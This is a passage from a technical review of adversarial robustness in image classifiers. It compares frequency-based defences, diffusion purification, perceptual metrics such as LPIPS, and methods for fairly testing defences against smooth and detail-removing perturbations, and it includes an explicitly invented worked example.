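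| CIFAR-10 images | Pushed high | No push | Pushed low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| Fog | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Impulse noise | 57.7% | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

Lower clean accuracy accounts for most of the harm from the low push, so the pattern is less of a straightforward trade-off between low-frequency changes and high-frequency noise than it looks. Fog lowered the model's accuracy by 21.8 percentage points without a push and 23.3 with one, and reduced contrast lowered it slightly less with the push than without. The push had a much clearer benefit against Gaussian noise, which lowered accuracy by 15.4 points without it and only 3.4 with it.

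Pushing the model towards high frequencies had the opposite effects, though the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. They mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100, where accuracy in fog and at reduced contrast changed by less than half a point. An ordinary CIFAR-100 model pushed towards low frequencies improved in fog, from 58.6% to 62.0%, so a gain at one end of the spectrum does not always require a loss at the other.

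The attacks in these experiments covered the whole defence, because the extra term affects only training and an attacker with the finished model's gradients has nothing else to adapt to. AutoAttack confirmed the result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 43.2% with the low push and 46.6% with PGD training. But all the attacks could use any frequency, so Chan and colleagues' claim about a trade-off rests on tests with corruptions. An optimised low-frequency attack might give a different result.

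*Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise combines adversarial training with loss terms that constrain a model's use of frequencies. Some combinations improved on adversarial training alone, but the constraints that helped most were not the ones that gave robustness by themselves. The paper suggests that adversarial training already biases models towards low frequencies, so a further constraint acts on a model with that bias.

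### Recovering fine detail

Zhang and colleagues think that adversarial training makes models neglect useful detail. They filtered CIFAR-10 images and gradually restored the higher frequencies. An adversarially trained model's accuracy levelled off early, whereas an ordinary model kept improving on clean images. The adversarially trained model was also much less confident of the right class when given only the high-frequency part of an image.

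Ignoring fine detail may be sensible if an attacker can easily corrupt it, as in the example of the dogs and cats. Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the detail remains informative even under attack. To recover it, they add a module after the network's first convolutional layer. A high-pass filter helps produce an attention map $A$, with values between 0 and 1, which divides the feature map $X$ into two parts:

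$$f_H = X \odot A, \qquad f_L = X \odot (1-A).$$

A small three-layer network $\varphi$ then transforms the high-frequency part, and the module passes on

$$\varphi(f_H) \odot A + f_L.$$

An extra loss term pushes the ratio of the sizes of $A$ and $1-A$ towards 0.1. If the map were uniform, a ratio of 0.1 would give the high-frequency part a weight of about 9%, so the module still weights the low-frequency part much more heavily. With PGD training, raising the target ratio usually improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

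The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. AWP is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's weights as well as the training images.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | With module | AWP training | With module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 51.7% | 53.8% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 27.9% | 30.3% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
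| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 54.7% | 57.6% | 57.1% | 60.7% |

The improvement ranges from 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points. With PGD training, clean accuracy also rose on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Five runs on CIFAR-10 differed by only a few tenths of a point, so the gain there is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less certain that the gain comes from high frequencies, because multiplying a feature map by $A$ does not filter it. If $A$ is 0.1 everywhere, $f_H$ is a fainter copy of the whole feature map, including its low frequencies. This may explain why networks trained on $f_H$ alone and $f_L$ alone performed similarly, with accuracies of 46.3% and 46.1% under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues take the 46.3% as evidence that high frequencies contain enough information for classification, but it is weak evidence if the two parts overlap heavily.

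The module of Bu and colleagues raises the same doubt. It favours low frequencies and improved the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 1.9 points. The module meant to recover high frequencies produced a similar gain, 1.2 points, on the same kind of network. The extra processing may therefore matter more than the choice of frequencies. Comparing the high-frequency module with one of equal size that does not separate frequencies would help settle this.

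Zhang and colleagues attacked the complete network, including the module. The attention map uses random noise, which could have made gradients unreliable, but they kept the noise fixed for all images. They also tried transfer attacks from three other networks, and the module raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points. One of these attacks alters the image's spectrum during the search so that the perturbation transfers better. It was the most damaging attack with or without the module, but it does not confine the perturbation to a frequency band. The experiments therefore do not show whether recovering fine detail makes a model more or less vulnerable to smooth perturbations.

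### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Another approach avoids training the classifier on attacks, so gaps in the training attacks cannot matter. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into photographs by removing a little noise at a time. In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to an incoming image, in the hope of drowning out any perturbation, and then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. For an attacked image $x'$, the noisy version is

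$$\sqrt{a}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. An ordinary classifier then labels the regenerated image.

Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested this on ImageNet against an attack that Kim and others had developed. The attacker can change the amplitudes $M$ and phases $\phi$ of an image's Fourier components, as well as its pixels:

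$$x' = F^{-1}\left(M\,\delta_{\text{mag}}\, e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right) + \delta_{\text{pixel}}.$$

The attack keeps amplitudes from becoming negative and clips the pixels to valid values. It raises the classifier's loss, with a penalty on the l2 distance from the original image. Reducing an amplitude removes part of the image, but the attack can also strengthen components, so it doesn't only remove detail. It also doesn't restrict the perturbation to low frequencies. In the examples that Amerehi and Healy show, the changes were mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at middle-to-low frequencies for two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B.

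The following accuracies are averages over five versions of the attack, which change amplitudes, phases, pixels or a combination of them. The tests used three random sets of 512 images.

| Classifier | Clean | Clean, purified | Attacked | Attacked, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 70.1% | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 76.0% | 0.9% | 74.7% |
| Swin-B | 84.6% | 78.8% | 0.01% | 77.3% |

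Purification reversed nearly all the damage. For the two transformers, accuracy on purified attacked images came within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on purified clean ones, even though the perturbations contained lower frequencies. However, purification lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.5 to 6.6 points.

These results greatly favour the defence because the attack was not adapted to it. Amerehi and Healy's attack loss includes only the classifier, and they report no attack that uses gradients through the purifier. This also makes their comparison with adversarial training uneven. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 39.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.2% with purification, but the attack targeted the whole defence in the first case and only part of it in the second.

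Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite adaptive attacks that exploit purification's reliance on randomness. They also tested a defence by Yagoda and others, who attached a classifier to a diffusion model's internal features and reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 17.3% when Huang and colleagues averaged the attack's gradients over the model's random noise. That system did not regenerate images, so the figure does not apply to purification, but both defences use random noise at test time.

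Smooth perturbations in particular may also cause trouble, because they concentrate their energy in a few DCT coefficients, while Gaussian noise has the same strength in all of them. Suppose a perturbation typically changes each pixel by $s$ and uses only the lowest block of coefficients, with ratio $r$. Since the DCT preserves energy, each coefficient in that block typically has size $s/r$.

Amerehi and Healy stop adding noise 15% of the way through the diffusion process. With the standard noise schedule, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.26 relative to the image, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The table compares this with perturbations with a typical change of 8/255.

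| Ratio $r$ | Typical coefficient | Compared with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all frequencies) | 0.03 | About one eighth |
| 1/8 | 0.25 | About equal |
| 1/32 | 1.0 | About four times |

The noise hides a perturbation spread over all frequencies but leaves a very smooth one clearly visible. A diffusion model could still remove the smooth perturbation if it looked unnatural, but soft changes in shading are common in photographs, so the model may leave it in place. The transformer results are encouraging, but the attack kept its perturbations small and did not have to survive the noise. An attack designed to survive it would probably use lower frequencies.

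### Using diffusion models during training

Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model in training only, which avoids the problem of randomness at test time. Their starting point is a strong form of adversarial training that adds millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model. They then make the classifier's internal features resemble those of the diffusion model. For an attacked training image $\hat{x}$ and a slightly noisy version $x_t$ of the original, the new loss is

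$$L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\, \cos\big(P(h(\hat{x})),\; h_{\text{diff}}(x_t)\big).$$

$L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $h$ and $h_{\text{diff}}$ give the features of the classifier and the diffusion model, and $P$ is a small network that maps between them. The cosine is largest when the two sets of features point in the same direction. Huang and colleagues keep the diffusion model's weights fixed and discard $P$ after training.

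| Dataset and network | Clean, before | Clean, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 94.4% | 95.1% | 71.3% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 68.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 74.4% | 76.3% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 74.7% | 76.9% | 54.9% | 55.5% |

The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robustness improved by at most about two points, but clean accuracy improved too. The finished classifier contains no purifier and no random step, so a white-box AutoAttack tests the entire defence. The ImageNet models also gained 4 to 5 points under l2 attacks, which were not used in their training.

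Huang and colleagues chose diffusion features partly because of their frequency behaviour. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, attacked it with PGD and averaged the Fourier magnitudes of the perturbations. The perturbations had less high-frequency energy than those from attacks on an ordinary network, and looked more like those from attacks on an adversarially trained one. The contrast was weaker on ImageNet because the ordinary transformer depended less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. This agrees with the findings of Maiya and colleagues.

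Despite the resemblance, the linear classifier still needed adversarial training to be competitive, although it withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a preference for low frequencies is not enough for robustness. Huang and colleagues scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows each model's relative sensitivity to different frequencies but not its overall sensitivity.

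A second analysis, which avoids that limitation, compared the input gradients of CIFAR-10 models trained with and without the diffusion features. The features reduced the gradient's overall size, especially at low frequencies, where most of the sensitivity lay. If low-frequency sensitivity were an unavoidable result of recognising objects, it should not have fallen while clean accuracy rose.

The training may have reduced the model's sensitivity by the same proportion at every frequency, even though the absolute drop was largest at low frequencies. A 10% cut lowers a sensitivity of 10 by 1 but a sensitivity of 1 by only 0.1, so the absolute drop is largest where sensitivity was highest.

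Huang and colleagues also tried features from a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. These features made the robust model more sensitive to middle and high frequencies, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6%, compared with 63.4% without added features and 64.1% with features from the diffusion model. Training on noisy images is therefore not enough to produce the benefit. The model trained with diffusion features has smaller gradients, which suggests that it should also resist low-frequency attacks better. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and Huang and colleagues did not attack the model with perturbations confined to low frequencies.

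## What do tests with high-frequency noise miss, and what would a fair test include?

Researchers usually test a defence by running PGD or a similar attack within a pixel budget. A good result can be misleading for three reasons. The attack may fail to find smooth perturbations that would work. A preprocessor may stop the attack only because it removes fine noise. The budget may exclude the damaging change, for example when flattening a strong texture alters pixels by more than $\varepsilon$. A stronger attack largely solves the first problem, and it can solve the second if it targets the whole system, including the preprocessor. But no attack within a pixel budget can test removals that exceed it.

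### What AutoAttack can and cannot find

AutoAttack, the usual stronger attack, combines four methods and counts a model as robust on an image only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square, tries random square patches of colour and uses only the model's scores, so it can succeed when misleading gradients make PGD fail.

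The budget already allows smooth perturbations, so an attack that always found the worst perturbation would measure worst-case accuracy without a separate low-frequency test. AutoAttack comes much closer to this than the single-step attacks that the ensemble-trained ImageNet network seemed to resist. But its failure to find a damaging perturbation doesn't prove that none exists, so a low-frequency attack is still a useful check.

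Running AutoAttack on the classifier alone and adding the preprocessor afterwards does not show that the whole system is robust. Sharma and colleagues tested a denoiser this way, and it stopped most attacks that could use any frequency but did not weaken the low-frequency ones. The tester has to attack the classifier and preprocessor together. This is simple for a blur, whose gradient is easy to compute. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the tester needs a smooth substitute, like the curve in AdvDrop. For random resizing, the tester should average the gradient over many random draws.

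The budget puts a hard limit on how much detail an attack can remove. Suppose the stripes in an animal's fur alternate between brightness levels of 80 and 120. Flattening them to 100 would change every pixel by 20 levels. With a budget of 8 levels per pixel, an attacker can only bring the stripes to 88 and 112, which leaves 60% of their contrast.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained a network against l-infinity attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then tested it against both l-infinity attacks and other kinds. They chose the attack strengths so that people would notice the changes about equally often. The network kept 55.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity budget, but only 3.7% with an l2 budget and 4.6% under an attack that warps the image.

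*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks into ensembles. These attacks search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, so the tester does not have to choose a single perturbation budget. However, the choice of norm still determines which changes count as small.

### Are smooth perturbations too visible to count?

The main objection to low-frequency tests is that people can see the perturbations. Sharma and colleagues judged theirs visible at 16/255 when the mask kept a block with $n$ of 128 or less, though the objects remained recognisable. They judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at 32/255. They based these judgements on example images, not on an experiment with viewers.

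Human contrast sensitivity helps explain the difference. People detect faint stripes best at a few cycles per degree of the visual field, where a cycle is one light and one dark stripe. Sensitivity is lower for broader stripes and falls steeply for much finer ones. An image 299 pixels wide with quarter-millimetre pixels spans about 10 degrees when viewed from 43 centimetres away. At that distance, the low mask with $n = 128$ permits up to 6.4 cycles per degree along each axis, which includes the most visible patterns. The high mask of the same size permits only patterns with at least 13.5 cycles per degree along one axis.

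Visibility therefore depends on the viewing distance and the pattern, neither of which affects a pixel norm. It also depends on the photograph, since grass or hair can hide grain but a soft patch of colour shows against a plain sky. Sharma and colleagues' smooth perturbations are visible at 16/255, although, as they point out, researchers had assumed that every perturbation within a small enough l-infinity budget would be invisible.

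Smooth perturbations are not always visible. Guo and colleagues computed imperceptible ones at a ratio of 1/8 that typically changed a pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, whereas Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 in their tests on defended ImageNet models. The objection is therefore strongest against those tests. If the attacks had been equally visible, the low-frequency attacker would have had to make smaller changes, and nobody knows how much of the attack's advantage would have remained.

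### Invisible changes or unchanged labels?

How much this matters depends on what a robust model has to withstand. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish two standards. Under the perceptual standard, an attacker may make any change that people cannot see. If $d^*(x, x')$ is how different two images look to a person, the attacker must keep

$$d^*(x, x') \le \varepsilon^*,$$

where $\varepsilon^*$ is the threshold of visibility. Under the unrestricted standard, the attacker may use any image to which people and the classifier give different labels.

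An advantage of the perceptual standard is that nobody has to check the label of the altered image, because two images that people cannot tell apart must have the same correct label. Visible tampering might also alert a person before it did any harm. Sharma and colleagues accept that defences should eventually cover visible changes but call robustness to invisible ones a reasonable first step.

The case for the broader standard is that attackers often don't need to hide their changes. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. Viewers also rarely have the original image for comparison, and may take a soft patch of colour for ordinary lighting. A classifier is still wrong if such a patch makes it label a dog as a lorry.

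The broader standard is closer to what users need from a classifier, unless someone compares each image with its original. But it requires someone to confirm that the label is unchanged, which can be difficult after heavy removal of detail. Visibility still matters, because a tester needs similarly visible changes to determine whether a model is weaker at low frequencies than at high ones.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that a model relying on low frequencies could resist invisible perturbations without adversarial training. Later results from Chan and colleagues count against this. They pushed ordinary models towards low frequencies, and the models still failed on almost every image under PGD.

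### Measuring visibility with LPIPS

To compare attacks at equal visibility, a tester needs some substitute for $d^*$. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Richard Zhang and others introduced in 2018, compares the values that two images produce inside a trained network. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of feature values. The calculation rescales each list to a length of 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the lists from all layers into one vector $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is

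$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2.$$

Suppose one position has two features, and an attack changes them from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The rescaled values change from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of about 0.28 before the division by layer size. If both features doubled instead, the distance would be zero, because only their proportions matter. The original LPIPS also weights the features according to human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues used the version without these weights.

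One study compared human judgments with LPIPS distance, calculated using an early ImageNet network called AlexNet. Participants saw an original image and an attacked one for a second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers and covered seven attacks at three strengths. Participants called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so they would call about that share of pairs different even if an attack were invisible. The share of attacked pairs they called different had a correlation of 0.94 with LPIPS distance.

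This correlation is good evidence that LPIPS can compare kinds of attack, but it uses averages for each attack, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image. None of the seven attacks was confined to low frequencies or designed only to remove detail, so the study does not show how well LPIPS compares those changes with grainy noise.

In the ImageNet comparison by Chen, Wang and colleagues, AdvDrop had a larger maximum pixel change than PGD but a higher structural similarity to the original photographs, so which attack counts as more noticeable depends on the measure. LPIPS should suit this kind of comparison better than a pixel norm, but it could understate the change when removing detail weakens all the features at a position by the same proportion.

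Kouni and colleagues argue that norms based on Gabor patterns also match human perception better than pixel norms do, and they propose tests that use structured sets of perturbations like theirs. Attackers can make norm-limited attacks less noticeable, too. *DASH* (2025) combines several such attacks using learned weights and a penalty for perceptual distortion. It reports better success rates and LPIPS scores than AdvAD, an attack designed to be hard to see. To compare frequency bands fairly, testers should therefore put equal effort into making each attack hard to notice.

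### Training and testing beyond pixel norms

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS to train more robust models. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual min-max objective but limits the attacker by LPIPS distance instead of a pixel norm. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ that maximises

$$\max_{k \neq y}\big(Z(x')_k - Z(x')_y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x') - \varepsilon\big).$$

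The first term grows as a wrong class overtakes the right one. The penalty is zero within the LPIPS budget and rises outside it. In a test, the attacker adjusts $\lambda$ and brings the final image back within the budget. PAT skips both steps to save time, so some training images slightly exceed the budget.

The following accuracies are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. "All five" is the share of images that a model classified correctly under every one of the five attacks (pixel-norm, JPEG, warping and recolouring).

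| Attack | l-infinity training | l2 training | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| l-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| l2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| JPEG coefficients | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Warping | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| LPIPS-limited | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

PAT more than doubled accuracy under all five attacks without training on any of them. Most of its advantage over l2 training was against warping and recolouring. It did slightly worse than l2 training against changes to JPEG coefficients, the closest of these attacks to AdvDrop, so the results give no reason to expect PAT to resist detail removal better. The attack within the LPIPS budget still succeeded against it on nearly every image.

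Kang and colleagues revised their benchmark of unforeseen attacks in 2023, with Maximilian Kaufmann as first author. The benchmark now contains 19 attacks outside the usual pixel norms, and its main score is a model's average accuracy under eight of them. Defenders may not train on these eight and must let the attacker compute gradients.

Pixel, one of the eight, is a white-box attack that divides the image into square blocks and moves the pixels in each block towards their average colour. It uses gradients to set how far the pixels in each block move. This removes detail finer than a block but also creates edges between blocks.

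| ImageNet model | Clean accuracy | Under l-infinity PGD, 4/255 | Under Pixel | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 5.2% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, l2 training at 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Vision transformer, l-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 11.9% | 25.8% |
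| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helped ResNet-50 against Pixel, but the attack still fooled the trained versions on more than 80% of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. Compared with the AdvDrop transfer tests, this is stronger evidence that an attacker with a robust model's gradients can fool it by removing detail. It doesn't show how well AdvDrop itself would work, because Pixel's block edges may cause some of the mistakes. Kang and colleagues ran a human study to check that people could still recognize the objects at the attack strength used for these results.

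DINOv2, a transformer trained on a very large set of unlabelled images, did best against Pixel and on average. It was much weaker than the adversarially trained transformer against PGD, although another table in the same paper gives its accuracy against PGD as 27.7%. A model's rank on a pixel-norm test is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles other changes.

PAT retained some advantage on the new benchmark, scoring 26.2% on a 100-class version, compared with 22.6% for the best model trained against pixel-norm attacks. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised PAT's score to 29.5%.

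More data has not solved the problem either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 models with six types of black-box attack, including colour changes and occlusion. Robustness grew only logarithmically with the amount of training data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data. Data quality and model size mattered more than the training method. Researchers are still proposing defences against mixed types of attack. One such defence, *TaFD* (2026), treats frequencies separately.

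### A worked test

A fair test would run every attack on the same images and count how many the complete system still classifies correctly. The table gives invented results for an adversarially trained ImageNet model and 1,000 photographs. The pixel-norm attacks have an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Test | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| No attack | 640 |
| AutoAttack, all frequencies | 350 |
| Low-frequency attack | 420 |
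| Middle-frequency attack | 510 |
| High-frequency attack | 580 |
| Detail removal chosen with gradients | 150 |
| Random removal of the same energy | 600 |

**Clean error.** The model gets 360 photographs wrong without any attack, so the tester should count an attack's successes only among the other 640.

A fair test would also include a strong attack that is not limited to low frequencies. AutoAttack is one such attack, and it fools the model on 290 of the 640 images (45%), leaving 350 correctly classified. If the low-frequency attack had left only 300 correct, AutoAttack would have missed successful perturbations on at least 50 images. The tester should then rerun AutoAttack with more steps and random restarts before trusting the figure of 350.

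**Attacks by frequency band.** The masks should keep equal numbers of components, and each attack should take enough steps for its success rate to level off. If masking pushes some pixels over the limit, the tester can multiply the whole perturbation by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\max_i |\delta_i|}.$$

Rescaling a perturbation to a fixed norm adds no new frequencies, unlike clipping. Suppose an adversarially trained model is most vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations at equal norm. The tester should then repeat the comparison at equal visibility, measured by how often viewers notice the change or by LPIPS, a perceptual distance metric. If low-frequency perturbations are no longer the most successful, their advantage at equal norm came from being more visible. If the frequency bands rank in the same order on an undefended model, adversarial training did not create the weakness.

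**White-box removal.** AdvDrop should use the defended model's own gradients, but it can strengthen coefficients as well as weaken them. For a purer test, the attacker can multiply each DCT coefficient $V_{p,q}$ of the photograph by a factor $s_{p,q}$ between 0 and 1:

$$x' = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(s \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_{p,q}} = V_{p,q}\, G_{p,q}.$$

Here $G$ is the DCT of the pixel gradient. Every factor starts at 1. The attacker lowers a factor wherever doing so reduces the adversarial loss $\ell$, and stops when the removed energy reaches a set limit. The factor for average brightness stays at 1.

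The comparison removes as much energy from each frequency band as the attack does, but it chooses the coefficients at random. In the example, the model labels 150 photographs correctly after the attack and 600 after random removal, so it depends heavily on the particular details that the attack removes. If both results had been 150, the photographs would have lost too much information for this model.

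The tester should repeat this at several removal limits. In their original benchmark, Kang and colleagues began with the largest distortion that barely affected a model trained against the attack, then increased it until that model's accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people. A similar range would show whether the tested model fails after a slight loss of texture or only after a severe one.

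A fair test would include attacks adapted to the defence. Suppose the developer adds a denoiser and the number of correct labels under AutoAttack rises from 350 to 560. If the attack used gradients from the classifier alone, the tester should repeat it with gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier. A fall to 360 would mean that the denoiser had mostly blocked perturbations designed without it. If the number stayed near 560, the denoiser would probably be giving real protection within this perturbation budget. The band and removal tests need the same adaptation.

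Viewers should label each attacked image without seeing the original, while a separate group compares the two images to measure how visible the change is. *SCOOTER* (2025) offers a framework for this kind of human evaluation. In the example, chosen removal caused 490 new mistakes. If viewers still recognise the object in 440 of those images, the model has failed on 440, and the other 50 are too damaged to count. If viewers recognise only 100, the attack has made most of the objects unrecognisable, and the tester should lower the removal limit before judging the model.
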